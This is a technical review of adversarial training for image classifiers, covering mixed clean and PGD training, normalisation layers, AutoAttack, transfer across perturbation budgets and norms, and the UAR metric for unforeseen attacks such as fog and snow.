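Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on PGD images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to the standard model. Most of what the network had learned from PGD images was therefore usable on clean ones. When they instead retrained a standard model's normalisation layers on PGD images, the model scored 0% under the long attack.

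Xie and Yuille reported an exception at a maximum perturbation of 8/255, where mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation produced networks that withstood strong attacks. They suggested that smaller perturbations leave the clean and PGD domains closer together.

### AdvProp and clean accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same switch for a different purpose, to raise accuracy on clean photographs. Its method, AdvProp, trains on clean and PGD images with separate batch normalisation layers, then discards the layers used for PGD images. The PGD images serve only as extra training data.

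On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the even larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. It also improved all four ResNets in the comparison by 0.4 to 0.8 points, whereas plain mixing with a single set of normalisation layers lowered their accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points.

Plain mixing harmed large EfficientNets much less. B7 reached 85.1% with it, almost as high as with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues also tested the AdvProp networks on clean images using the set of layers meant for PGD images. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet but only 1.9 for B7, so larger networks seem to represent the two kinds of image more similarly.

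The gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the exact form of PGD. B7 did just as well when the attack started from the clean image instead of a random point, and when it skipped the projection step. These attacks are closely related, but the result suggests that the network learns something more general than the quirks of one algorithm. Training still has to include clean images. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports a similar benefit for vision transformers and finds that the loss on clean images is crucial to it.

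### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision transformers allow a clearer test of the hypothesis because they normally use *layer normalisation*, which works on one image at a time. If mixed training fails because of averaging over unlike images, vision transformers should not have this problem.

In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) ran this test on ImageNet with ViT-B16, a transformer with 86 million parameters. They used untargeted attacks at 4/255, with two PGD steps in training and 40 in testing. The network takes in image patches and a learned vector called the classification token. In some runs, they used separate tokens for clean and PGD images and shared everything else.

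| Training of ViT-B16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| PGD images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, separate tokens, clean token in use | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, separate tokens, PGD token in use | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Mixed training failed completely even without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation could not have caused the failure. Adding a second token, with only 768 extra parameters, restored most of the robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues do not explain why this small change has such a large effect.

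They found similar results with ResNet-50. When clean and PGD images shared all of the network's parameters, it had almost no robustness after mixed training, whether it used batch, layer or group normalisation. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation scales and shifts fixed this in all three cases. With batch normalisation, the separate scales and shifts worked even when both kinds of image shared a single set of averages.

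The batch normalisation result alone isn't decisive, because a separate scale and shift can have the same effect as separate averages. In the example above, a scale of 1.7 and a shift of −1.5 would put the PGD values at −1 and +1, while the clean values would keep their own scale and shift. The failures with layer and group normalisation are much harder to reconcile with Xie and Yuille's explanation, because those layers never average over clean and PGD images together.

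The group normalisation result also contradicts Xie and Yuille's. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to their stronger, untargeted attack, which exposes failures that a targeted attack can miss. The number of attack steps used in training may matter too. Rebuffi and colleagues used two and Xie and Yuille used 30, and Xie and Yuille's own mixed network with batch normalisation lost all its robustness when they cut the number to five.

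Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed every normalisation layer from ResNet-50 and trained it on an equal mixture of clean and PGD images at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 59.28% with batch normalisation to 74.06% without it, which they attribute to removing the averages that clean and PGD images shared. But accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack rose only from 6.23% to 9.36%, so mixed training still did not work well. The 6.23% also casts doubt on Xie and Yuille's exception at this budget, which they had tested with targeted attacks.

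No comparable test of ConvNeXt seems to exist. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, so the nearest substitute is probably the ResNet-50 with layer normalisation, which also failed.

### Two domains or two tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested the two parts of Xie and Yuille's remedy separately, though only on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 16/255, a network trained on both clean and PGD images with ordinary batch normalisation had 0.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using separate averages alone raised this to 10.64%, and using separate scales and shifts alone raised it to 23.43%. Using both gave 23.14%, so separate averages added nothing once the scales and shifts were separate.

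They also found a flaw in a plot that Xie and Yuille had used to show how far apart the two domains were. The plot compared the averages in the clean layers with those in the PGD layers. But the clean and PGD images had passed through earlier layers with different scales and shifts, which would change the averages even if the images were identical. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both, the averages were nearly the same.

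In a standard model, random noise of up to 16/255 shifted the averages about as much as PGD perturbations of the same size. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6% with the noise and to zero with PGD, so the shift in averages can't be what makes adversarial images hard to classify.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixed training gives the network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness under attack, which compete for the same parameters. Two separate final layers on an otherwise shared network gave 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the separation need not involve normalisation. A fully shared network reached 23.60% with a penalty for differences between its outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. That result may not carry over to ImageNet, where Xie and Yuille had tried a similar penalty, adversarial logit pairing, and gained only 2.1 points over their baseline.

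Clean and PGD images do seem to need some separate parameters, on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, but incompatible batch averages are at most part of the reason. *SOLAR* (2025) still gives the original explanation, justifying separate batch normalisation by a mismatch between the two distributions.

### Overfitting or different statistics

A network can need separate parameters for two kinds of image without having overfitted to either. *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) used separate batch normalisation and final layers so that a single ResNet-34 could classify both handwritten digits and small photographs, and this separation is not evidence that the network overfitted to the digits. Xie and Yuille measured all their accuracies on validation photographs, so both settings of their switch worked on pictures that the network had never trained on.

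Xie and Yuille's fully shared five-step network did well under short attacks but scored zero under long ones with the same norm and budget. A difference in statistics between clean and PGD images doesn't explain that result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' shared network similarly scored 49.75% under ten PGD steps and 7.03% under AutoAttack. Including clean images may train the network to detect the typical marks of a short PGD attack and treat images with those marks differently. A stronger attack could then find perturbations without them. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

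Separate parameters don't always prevent this kind of overfitting either. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained their two-token transformer with single-step attacks, its robust accuracy was 0%. When they used two-step PGD and gave the PGD images slightly more weight, its accuracy was 52.19% under PGD and 49.55% under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack.

Most robust ImageNet models are trained only on perturbed images, which avoids the conflict. Xie and Yuille's retraining experiment suggests that these models are still partly tuned to PGD images, and that this lowers their clean accuracy. But the retraining changed scales and shifts as well as averages, and it may have switched the network from one task to the other. In the two-token transformer, the clean token gave higher clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

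There is no sharp boundary between the two settings. Rebuffi and colleagues blended the two tokens in varying proportions and found that clean accuracy traded off smoothly against robustness. When they instead averaged the parameters of two separately trained transformers, one standard and one robust, an equal average classified only 0.14% of clean images correctly. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a shared network on CIFAR-10 with scales and shifts that vary with the perturbation budget. With the budget as an input, their ResNet-18 scored 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, close to or better than networks trained for each budget alone. This suggests that clean images are more like the zero end of a range of budgets than a separate domain.

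## Other attacks, budgets and norms

Xie and Yuille's five-step mixed network had specialised in the attack it was trained on. Networks trained only on perturbed images could have done the same. The mildest test of this is an attack that searches better for perturbations within the same budget. An attack with a different budget differs more from the training attack, and one with a different norm differs more still.

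### How AutoAttack works

PGD often misses perturbations that would fool a network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame its fixed step size and its loss function. No single step size suits every network, and extra steps don't make up for a bad step size, because the loss stops rising after the first few.

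Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted set, and checks progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation so far.

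PGD can fail because its usual loss, *cross-entropy*, depends on the scale of the network's outputs. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose it gives a photograph of a beagle the logits 10 for beagle, 7 for basset and 4 for fox, so that the probability of beagle is about 95%. If the network multiplied all its logits by 100, its predictions would stay the same, but the probability of beagle would round to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy would then be zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow, and the network would look robust without being any harder to fool.

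Croce and Hein therefore add a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, while $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For the beagle, the formula gives (7 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value. A positive value means the network misclassifies the picture.

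AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which accepts any wrong answer.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, which makes a separate attempt for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and also tries nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and uses only the network's output scores.

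An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks in AutoAttack. Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four, but it needs no gradients, so it can reveal when a network seems robust only because its gradients are misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, most of them for CIFAR-10. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, by more than ten points for 13 of them. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted attack.

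### A better search within the same limit

Two of those 49 models were for ImageNet. Both came from MadryLab, one trained against L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. Croce and Hein tested them on 1,000 validation images.

| Attack | Accuracy of the L-infinity model at 4/255 | Accuracy of the L2 model at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| PGD, as originally reported | 33.4% | 35.1% |
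| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss, untargeted | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss, nine targets | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| FAB, nine targets | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| All four parts of AutoAttack | 27.6% | 28.3% |

The untargeted version of the new loss isn't part of AutoAttack. On its own, the new loss made little difference. Most of the extra drop in accuracy came from targeting nine wrong classes in turn. This makes sense with 1,000 classes, because the easiest class to push an image towards may not be the one the plain gradient points to.

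Square Attack did much worse than the gradient-based attacks. Out of a thousand photographs, it and FAB together fooled the L-infinity model on only one that both versions of Auto-PGD had failed on. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should have found many more if these models owed their scores to misleading gradients. The original PGD tests overstated robustness by six or seven points, but a more thorough PGD corrected this, so the models' robustness wasn't limited to one narrow version of the attack.

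Newer models have smaller gaps. For a study of human and machine categorisation, Reznik and colleagues chose four networks trained on three-step PGD at 4/255 and checked their accuracy on 1,000 validation photographs.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
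| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |

The 100-step attack takes 33 times as many steps as the training attack, and AutoAttack adds other losses, targets and a gradient-free search. Under AutoAttack, Swin-L still correctly classified 97% of the photographs that it got right under PGD. If a network had learned to resist only three-step PGD, its accuracy would have collapsed, as that of Xie and Yuille's mixed network did under long attacks. I think this is enough to reject the narrowest form of overfitting to PGD for these four models.

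It is hard to say why the gap is larger for ResNet-101, because that network has a different architecture from the other three, fewer parameters, a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation. The absolute scores also depend on which photographs are tested. The same Swin-L scores 59.6% under AutoAttack on the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained models with plain adversarial training, using five-step PGD at 4/255 for only ten epochs. Its ViT-B scored 33.18% under 20-step PGD, 32.93% under 100-step PGD and 28.81% under AutoAttack. Its Swin-B scored 40.72%, 40.30% and 37.91%. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps therefore lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while switching from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered it by about another two to four points.

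AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, because researchers now develop models with it in mind. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models on RobustBench, partly to catch defences adapted to AutoAttack.

### Training with a single step

Overfitting to the attack does happen when training uses only one step. A single-step attack uses only the gradient at its starting point, so the network can change that gradient to make the step land somewhere harmless. The loss may still be high at other points inside the limit, and an attack that recomputes the gradient on the way will find them. When this develops during training, it is called catastrophic overfitting, and accuracy under multi-step attacks drops towards zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Rebuffi and colleagues' two-token transformer, which had 0% robust accuracy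 after single-step training, looks like an ImageNet case.

A milder case, which ten-step PGD did not reveal, appeared in work on XCiT, a family of vision transformers. With single-step training, XCiT-L12, the largest of three models, scored 52.22% under ten-step PGD, slightly above the medium-sized XCiT-M12 at 51.50%. Under the stronger standard test, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports only 43.78% for the large model, while RobustBench lists the medium one at 45.24%. Retraining the large model with two steps raised its score to 47.60%.

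But single-step training doesn't always fail on ImageNet. When Singh and colleagues trained the small ConvNeXt-T with one step of Auto-PGD, it reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.5% for two steps. A third step added 0.7 points in a longer run, and only 0.14 points for the larger ConvNeXt-B. All these networks started from a fully trained standard model, which may have helped keep single-step training stable.

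*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) splits training into a long first stage on small images and a short second stage at full size. When the second stage used three-step PGD, ViT-B/16 scored 52.5% under 20-step PGD whether the first stage used one step or three. Using one step in both stages lowered this to 50.6%. If robustness were closely tied to the number of PGD steps in training, these changes should have affected it far more.

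### Larger and smaller budgets

The next change is to the budget. Hou and Liu argue that robust models often overfit to one budget, and support this by training separate networks at five budgets and testing each network at all five. Their datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, all of them small. These are the results for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet under 20-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
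|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 60.40% | 35.29% | 5.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 60.23% | 52.95% | 47.03% | 36.28% | 7.23% |
| 2/255 | 58.17% | 52.67% | 48.21% | 41.35% | 21.45% |
| 4/255 | 55.44% | 51.36% | 47.94% | 42.58% | 33.46% |
| 8/255 | 51.50% | 48.24% | 45.77% | 41.87% | 36.76% |

At every test budget, the network trained at that budget performs best. Hou and Liu found the same pattern in nearly every case on the other two datasets. One exception was on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of 4/255, where a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 slightly outperformed the one trained at 4/255 (65.71% against 65.51%).

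I don't think "overfit" is the right word for most of these results. A network trained at too small a budget does very badly against large perturbations, while one trained at too large a budget loses only a few points of accuracy against small ones, because its clean accuracy is lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network trained at 8/255 recognises fewer clean images than the one trained at 4/255, but it keeps 81% of its correct answers under a 4/255 attack, compared with 77% for the other network.

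Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-B trained only at a budget of 4/255 and tested it at other budgets on full-size ImageNet images.

| Test budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.9% | – |
| 2/255 | 66.9% | 9.0 |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 10.8 |
| 6/255 | 43.8% | 12.3 |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 13.4 |

This network's accuracy declines smoothly as the attack budget passes 4/255, the budget it was trained at. If the network were closely fitted to that budget, its accuracy should hold up until 4/255 and then fall sharply. Its 30.4% accuracy at 8/255 is also close to what training at 8/255 achieves. When Singh and colleagues trained it for another 25 epochs at 8/255, its accuracy at that budget rose to 33.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%. An XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from the start reached only 28.7% at the same budget.

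Most of the drop in accuracy beyond 4/255 comes from the stronger attack, and only about three points could come from the model specialising in the smaller budget. This result is from one large network, so smaller ImageNet models might be more tightly fitted to the budget they were trained on.

### How the three norms differ

A change of norm alters the shape of the permitted set as well as its size. Four simple perturbations of a picture with 224 by 224 pixels show how the sets differ under the limits that Singh and colleagues use:

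| Perturbation | L-infinity norm (limit 4/255) | L2 norm (limit 2) | L1 norm (limit 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| Every value moves by 1.3/255 | 1.3/255 | 2 | 776 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255/255 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 25 pixels go from black to white | 255/255 | 8.7 | 75 |

The faint noise in the top row lies at a corner of the L-infinity set, and its L2 norm is three times the L2 limit. A single white pixel is within the L2 and L1 limits but far outside the L-infinity limit.

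The L2 and L-infinity sets overlap where the change is spread out. An L2 perturbation of length 2 that changes every value it touches equally stays within 4/255 if it touches at least 16,256 values, about 11% of the image. If it touches fewer, it exceeds that limit, and a network trained under L-infinity has not been trained on such perturbations. An L2 attacker can choose these more concentrated perturbations. L1 attacks gain even more from concentration, since an L1 budget of 75 spread over the whole image would change each value by only about an eighth of 1/255.

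Training under L-infinity should give partial protection against L2 attacks and little against L1 attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) found roughly this pattern in networks trained under a single norm. L2 lies between the other two norms, and training under L1 also gave good robustness to L2 attacks.

### The first layers and the training recipe

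How much protection carries over to other norms on ImageNet depends heavily on the network. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXts and vision transformers only under L-infinity at 4/255, using two steps of Auto-PGD, then tested them with AutoAttack under L-infinity, L1 and L2 on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

One change was to the *stem*, the layers that first turn pixels into features. The original ConvNeXt has a patch stem, which cuts the picture into separate four-by-four-pixel squares and converts each in one step. The replacement is a convolutional stem, which shrinks the picture gradually with two layers of small overlapping filters and adds almost no parameters. The table gives robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-T with each stem as the training recipe improves.

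| Training recipe | L-infinity: patch / convolutional | L2: patch / convolutional | L1: patch / convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random parameters, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% / 37.6% | 28.9% / 40.2% | 8.8% / 18.6% |
| Starting from a standard model | 41.6% / 42.2% | 42.4% / 42.4% | 18.9% / 19.7% |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 46.5% / 47.5% | 38.1% / 47.8% | 14.9% / 24.6% |
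| With 300 epochs as well | 48.6% / 49.5% | 38.0% / 48.4% | 14.9% / 24.5% |

In the simplest recipe, the new stem added half a point under L-infinity, 11.3 points under L2 and 9.8 under L1, so the standard L-infinity test alone would have made the two networks look equal. The two final networks are also within a point of each other under L-infinity but about ten points apart under the other norms.

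Heavy augmentation gives the clearest sign of specialisation. It raised the patch-stem network's L-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points and its clean accuracy by 1.6, but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3 points and its L1 accuracy by 4.0. Because the network improved on new photographs, both clean and under the kind of attack used in training, overfitting to the training photographs can't explain its losses under the other attacks. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved all three robust accuracies by about five points, so L-infinity training doesn't inevitably cause this specialisation.

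Longer training has a similar but weaker effect. Going from 50 to 300 epochs raised the L-infinity accuracy of the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points but did not improve its L2 or L1 accuracy. ViT-S, a small vision transformer that also has a patch stem, gained 4.8 points under L-infinity and lost 1.1 under L1. An isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the same resolution throughout, gained 5.7 points under L-infinity and lost 2.8 under L1. None of this would show up as robust overfitting, because accuracy under the training attack was still rising.

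The stem can't be the whole explanation, because starting from a standard model made the two ConvNeXt-T networks almost equally robust under every norm, and they separated again only after heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues leave open why the convolutional stem helps, but they found that it also helps other architectures. It raised L1 accuracy from 4.0% to 23.8% for the isotropic ConvNeXt in the simplest recipe, and from 15.1% to 20.4% for ViT-S. Removing the convolutional stem from InternImage, a recent network, left L-infinity robustness unchanged but reduced robustness to L1 and L2 attacks.

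Robustness across norms also depends on parts of the architecture other than the stem. Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S that another group had trained for 100 epochs with single-step attacks. The two models scored similarly under L-infinity, at 35.5% and 36.6%. Under L2, the ResNet scored 18.2% and the transformer 41.4%, and under L1 they scored 3.9% and 21.8%. The older ResNets that supply much of the evidence about robust ImageNet models may therefore be robust to an unusually narrow range of attacks. Conclusions about overfitting to noise that are based on a ResNet-50 may not hold for a transformer.

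These accuracies depend on the chosen limits of 2 and 75, so they don't show how much L1 or L2 robustness an L-infinity model should have. A fairer comparison is with the accuracy the same network reaches when trained against the attack being tested.

### Training against several norms

Croce and Hein (2021) make that comparison, with their most detailed results on CIFAR-10. They took a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks and trained it for three more epochs against attacks in several norms.

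Croce and Hein compared several ways of training a model to resist L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. MAX, a method from Tramèr and Boneh, runs all three attacks on every image and trains on whichever raises the model's loss most, which takes about three times as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, leaves out L2 and alternates between L1 and L-infinity attacks, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

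Their reason for leaving out L2 is geometric. In a linear classifier, a flat boundary separates two classes. If that boundary misses the whole L1 set and the whole L-infinity set around a picture, it also misses every straight line between a point in one and a point in the other. The classifier therefore resists all the perturbations on those lines as well. The largest L2 set that fits into this combined region has radius

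$$r_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ are the L1 and L-infinity budgets and $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, the radius is about 0.61, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Without the lines in between, it would be only 0.22. The argument is weaker for ImageNet: budgets of 75 and 4/255 give a radius of about 1.08, roughly half of the L2 limit of 2. Neural networks aren't linear either, so Croce and Hein offer the formula only as a rule of thumb.

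| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After L-infinity training | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| After three more epochs with MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| After three more epochs with E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

By this measure, the original network's robustness was very narrow. It resisted L1 attacks on 7.7% of images, while the same architecture could reach 48.7%. However, three epochs are too few to learn a new way of recognising images, so most of what the network learned from L-infinity training must have been usable against L1 attacks too. The extra training lowered L-infinity accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by one point, a mild form of the trade-off between norms that Tramèr and Boneh predicted.

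Croce and Hein report that a single epoch was enough on ImageNet, where the method produced the first model robust under all three norms. The method also worked for vision transformers. Models do specialise in one norm, then, but brief training seems to make them robust under the others as well.

### Do good designs carry over?

If robust models usually specialised in one norm, a model's L-infinity score would be a poor guide to its resistance to other attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested this kind of transfer by further training 40 pretrained networks in six ways, always against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. It then measured their accuracy on clean images, under attacks in all three norms and under common corruptions. The six datasets were small, with subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, and did not include ImageNet.

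After 50 epochs of training all parameters, the networks ranked fairly similarly across the different tests, with an average correlation of 0.795. Agreement was higher among large networks (0.850) than among small ones (0.611). However, the average ignores the sign of each correlation, so a strong trade-off between two tests would also count as agreement. Even when the correlation is high, individual networks can be exceptions as large as the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T, particularly if some of the networks compared do poorly on every test.

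*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also found that convolutional networks performed best on all six datasets, whereas in Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments transformers were the most robust to L1 and L2 attacks. The two results needn't conflict, since the networks in the newer, six-dataset comparison had different pretraining and much less training data.

### More photographs and the current records

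Wang and colleagues have the strongest evidence that L-infinity training can protect against attacks in other norms. They trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, first on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and then on ImageNet. They used only L-infinity attacks in training.

RobustBench's public table, whose newest ImageNet entry dates from September 2024, does not include this network. The top two entries are versions of Swin-L, at 59.68% and 59.56%.

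| Model | Main training data | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| Swin-L, first on RobustBench | ImageNet | 78.6% | 59.7% | – | – |
| ViT-g (Wang and colleagues) | DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

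ViT-g's lead isn't just a matter of higher clean accuracy. It keeps 56% of its correct answers under the L1 attack, compared with 42% for ViT-B. (Testing at a higher resolution can also raise L1 and L2 scores considerably, and ViT-g finished its training on larger pictures than the others.)

Because ViT-g differs from earlier models in size, data and length of training, it is unclear from its scores which of these helped. In a smaller experiment that isolates the data, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L, a transformer between ViT-B and ViT-g in size, on the same number of pictures drawn either from ImageNet or from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million photographs. The larger collection raised clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. They had also found in early experiments that training ViT-L for longer on ImageNet alone brought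 diminishing gains.

More varied photographs therefore help even when the amount of training stays the same. This suggests that having only ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs limits robustness, although the gain here is modest. Wang and colleagues don't report L1 or L2 results for this pair of networks, so we don't know whether more varied photographs also make a network less specialised in its training norm.

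## Attacks that imitate fog, snow and distortion

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks all add a perturbation to the pixel values and limit its size by a norm. A network could learn to ignore such noise without getting better at recognising a dog through fog. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using attacks that change a picture in other ways. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and then ran all eight attacks on every network.

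The experiments used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class, because training that many networks on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute. The images were full size and the networks were ResNet-50s. As in Xie and Yuille's experiments, each attack tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

### Five attacks without a pixel norm

Three of the eight attacks are the familiar L-infinity, L2 and L1. The other five are:

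- **JPEG.** JPEG compression describes each small patch of a picture as a mixture of wave patterns. The attack changes the amount of each pattern, up to a limit, and converts the result back to pixels.
- **Fog.** Graphics software draws fog with an algorithm that fills the picture with a random cloudy texture. The attack chooses the algorithm's parameters instead of leaving them to chance.
- **Snow.** Small flakes cover random spots in the picture, and the attack adjusts their brightness and direction.
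- **Gabor.** Patches of wavy stripes partly hide the picture. The attack adjusts properties such as their orientation.
- **Elastic.** The attack warps the picture by moving its contents short distances. It smooths the movements, so neighbouring pixels shift together.

These attacks follow the network's gradients, much as PGD does, but they adjust flakes, stripes or displacements instead of individual pixel values. If a network resists L-infinity attacks but fails against these, the kind of change explains the failure more than the search method does. The search method still matters a great deal. In Kang and colleagues' sample images, the optimised snow is fainter than random snow but fools the network more effectively.

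### Why one size of distortion is not enough

An L-infinity limit of 4 and an Elastic limit of 4 measure different things, so researchers have to choose which sizes to compare, and a poor choice can change the conclusion. One network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist slight Elastic warping well, but larger warps showed that its robustness hadn't carried over. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the work, warns that testing too narrow a range can even reverse the result.

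Kang and colleagues therefore calibrated each attack against networks trained to resist it. At the smallest distortion size, such a network's accuracy is within three points of 87%, almost as high as on clean images. The largest size either reduces the network's accuracy to below 25% or starts to confuse people. They repeatedly doubled the size between these limits, then picked the six sizes whose difficulty best matched L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

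### UAR and mUAR

The calibration also supplies a standard of comparison. For an attack $A$ at size $\epsilon_k$, the *adversarial training accuracy*, or ATA, is the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 trained against $A$ achieved. *Unforeseen Attack Robustness*, or UAR, compares a network $M$ with that standard over all six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

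A score near 100 means that the network copes about as well as one that trained on the attack. The mean over six attacks, mUAR, leaves out L-infinity and L2 because defences commonly train on those:

$$\mathrm{mUAR} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\right]$$

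Here is an example for Snow. The middle row holds the published ATA values, and the bottom row is invented.

| Snow size | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 84.0% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 41.2% | 409.1 |
| Accuracy of the network | 70% | 62% | 50% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 202 |

The network's UAR against Snow is 100 × 202/409.1, or 49.4. If it scored 40 against L1, 50 against Elastic, 60 against JPEG, 20 against Fog and 38 against Gabor, its mUAR would be 42.9.

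This network has hardly any robustness to heavy snow, although its UAR of 49 could be read as half the robustness of a snow-trained network. Nine-tenths of its total comes from the three lightest sizes, where accuracy depends considerably on how well the network classifies clean images. A difference in UAR between two networks may therefore partly reflect a difference in their clean accuracy.

### The result for L-infinity training

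As the L-infinity training budget rises, robustness to L-infinity attacks keeps improving until budget 16, while mUAR stops improving much earlier.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L-infinity | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
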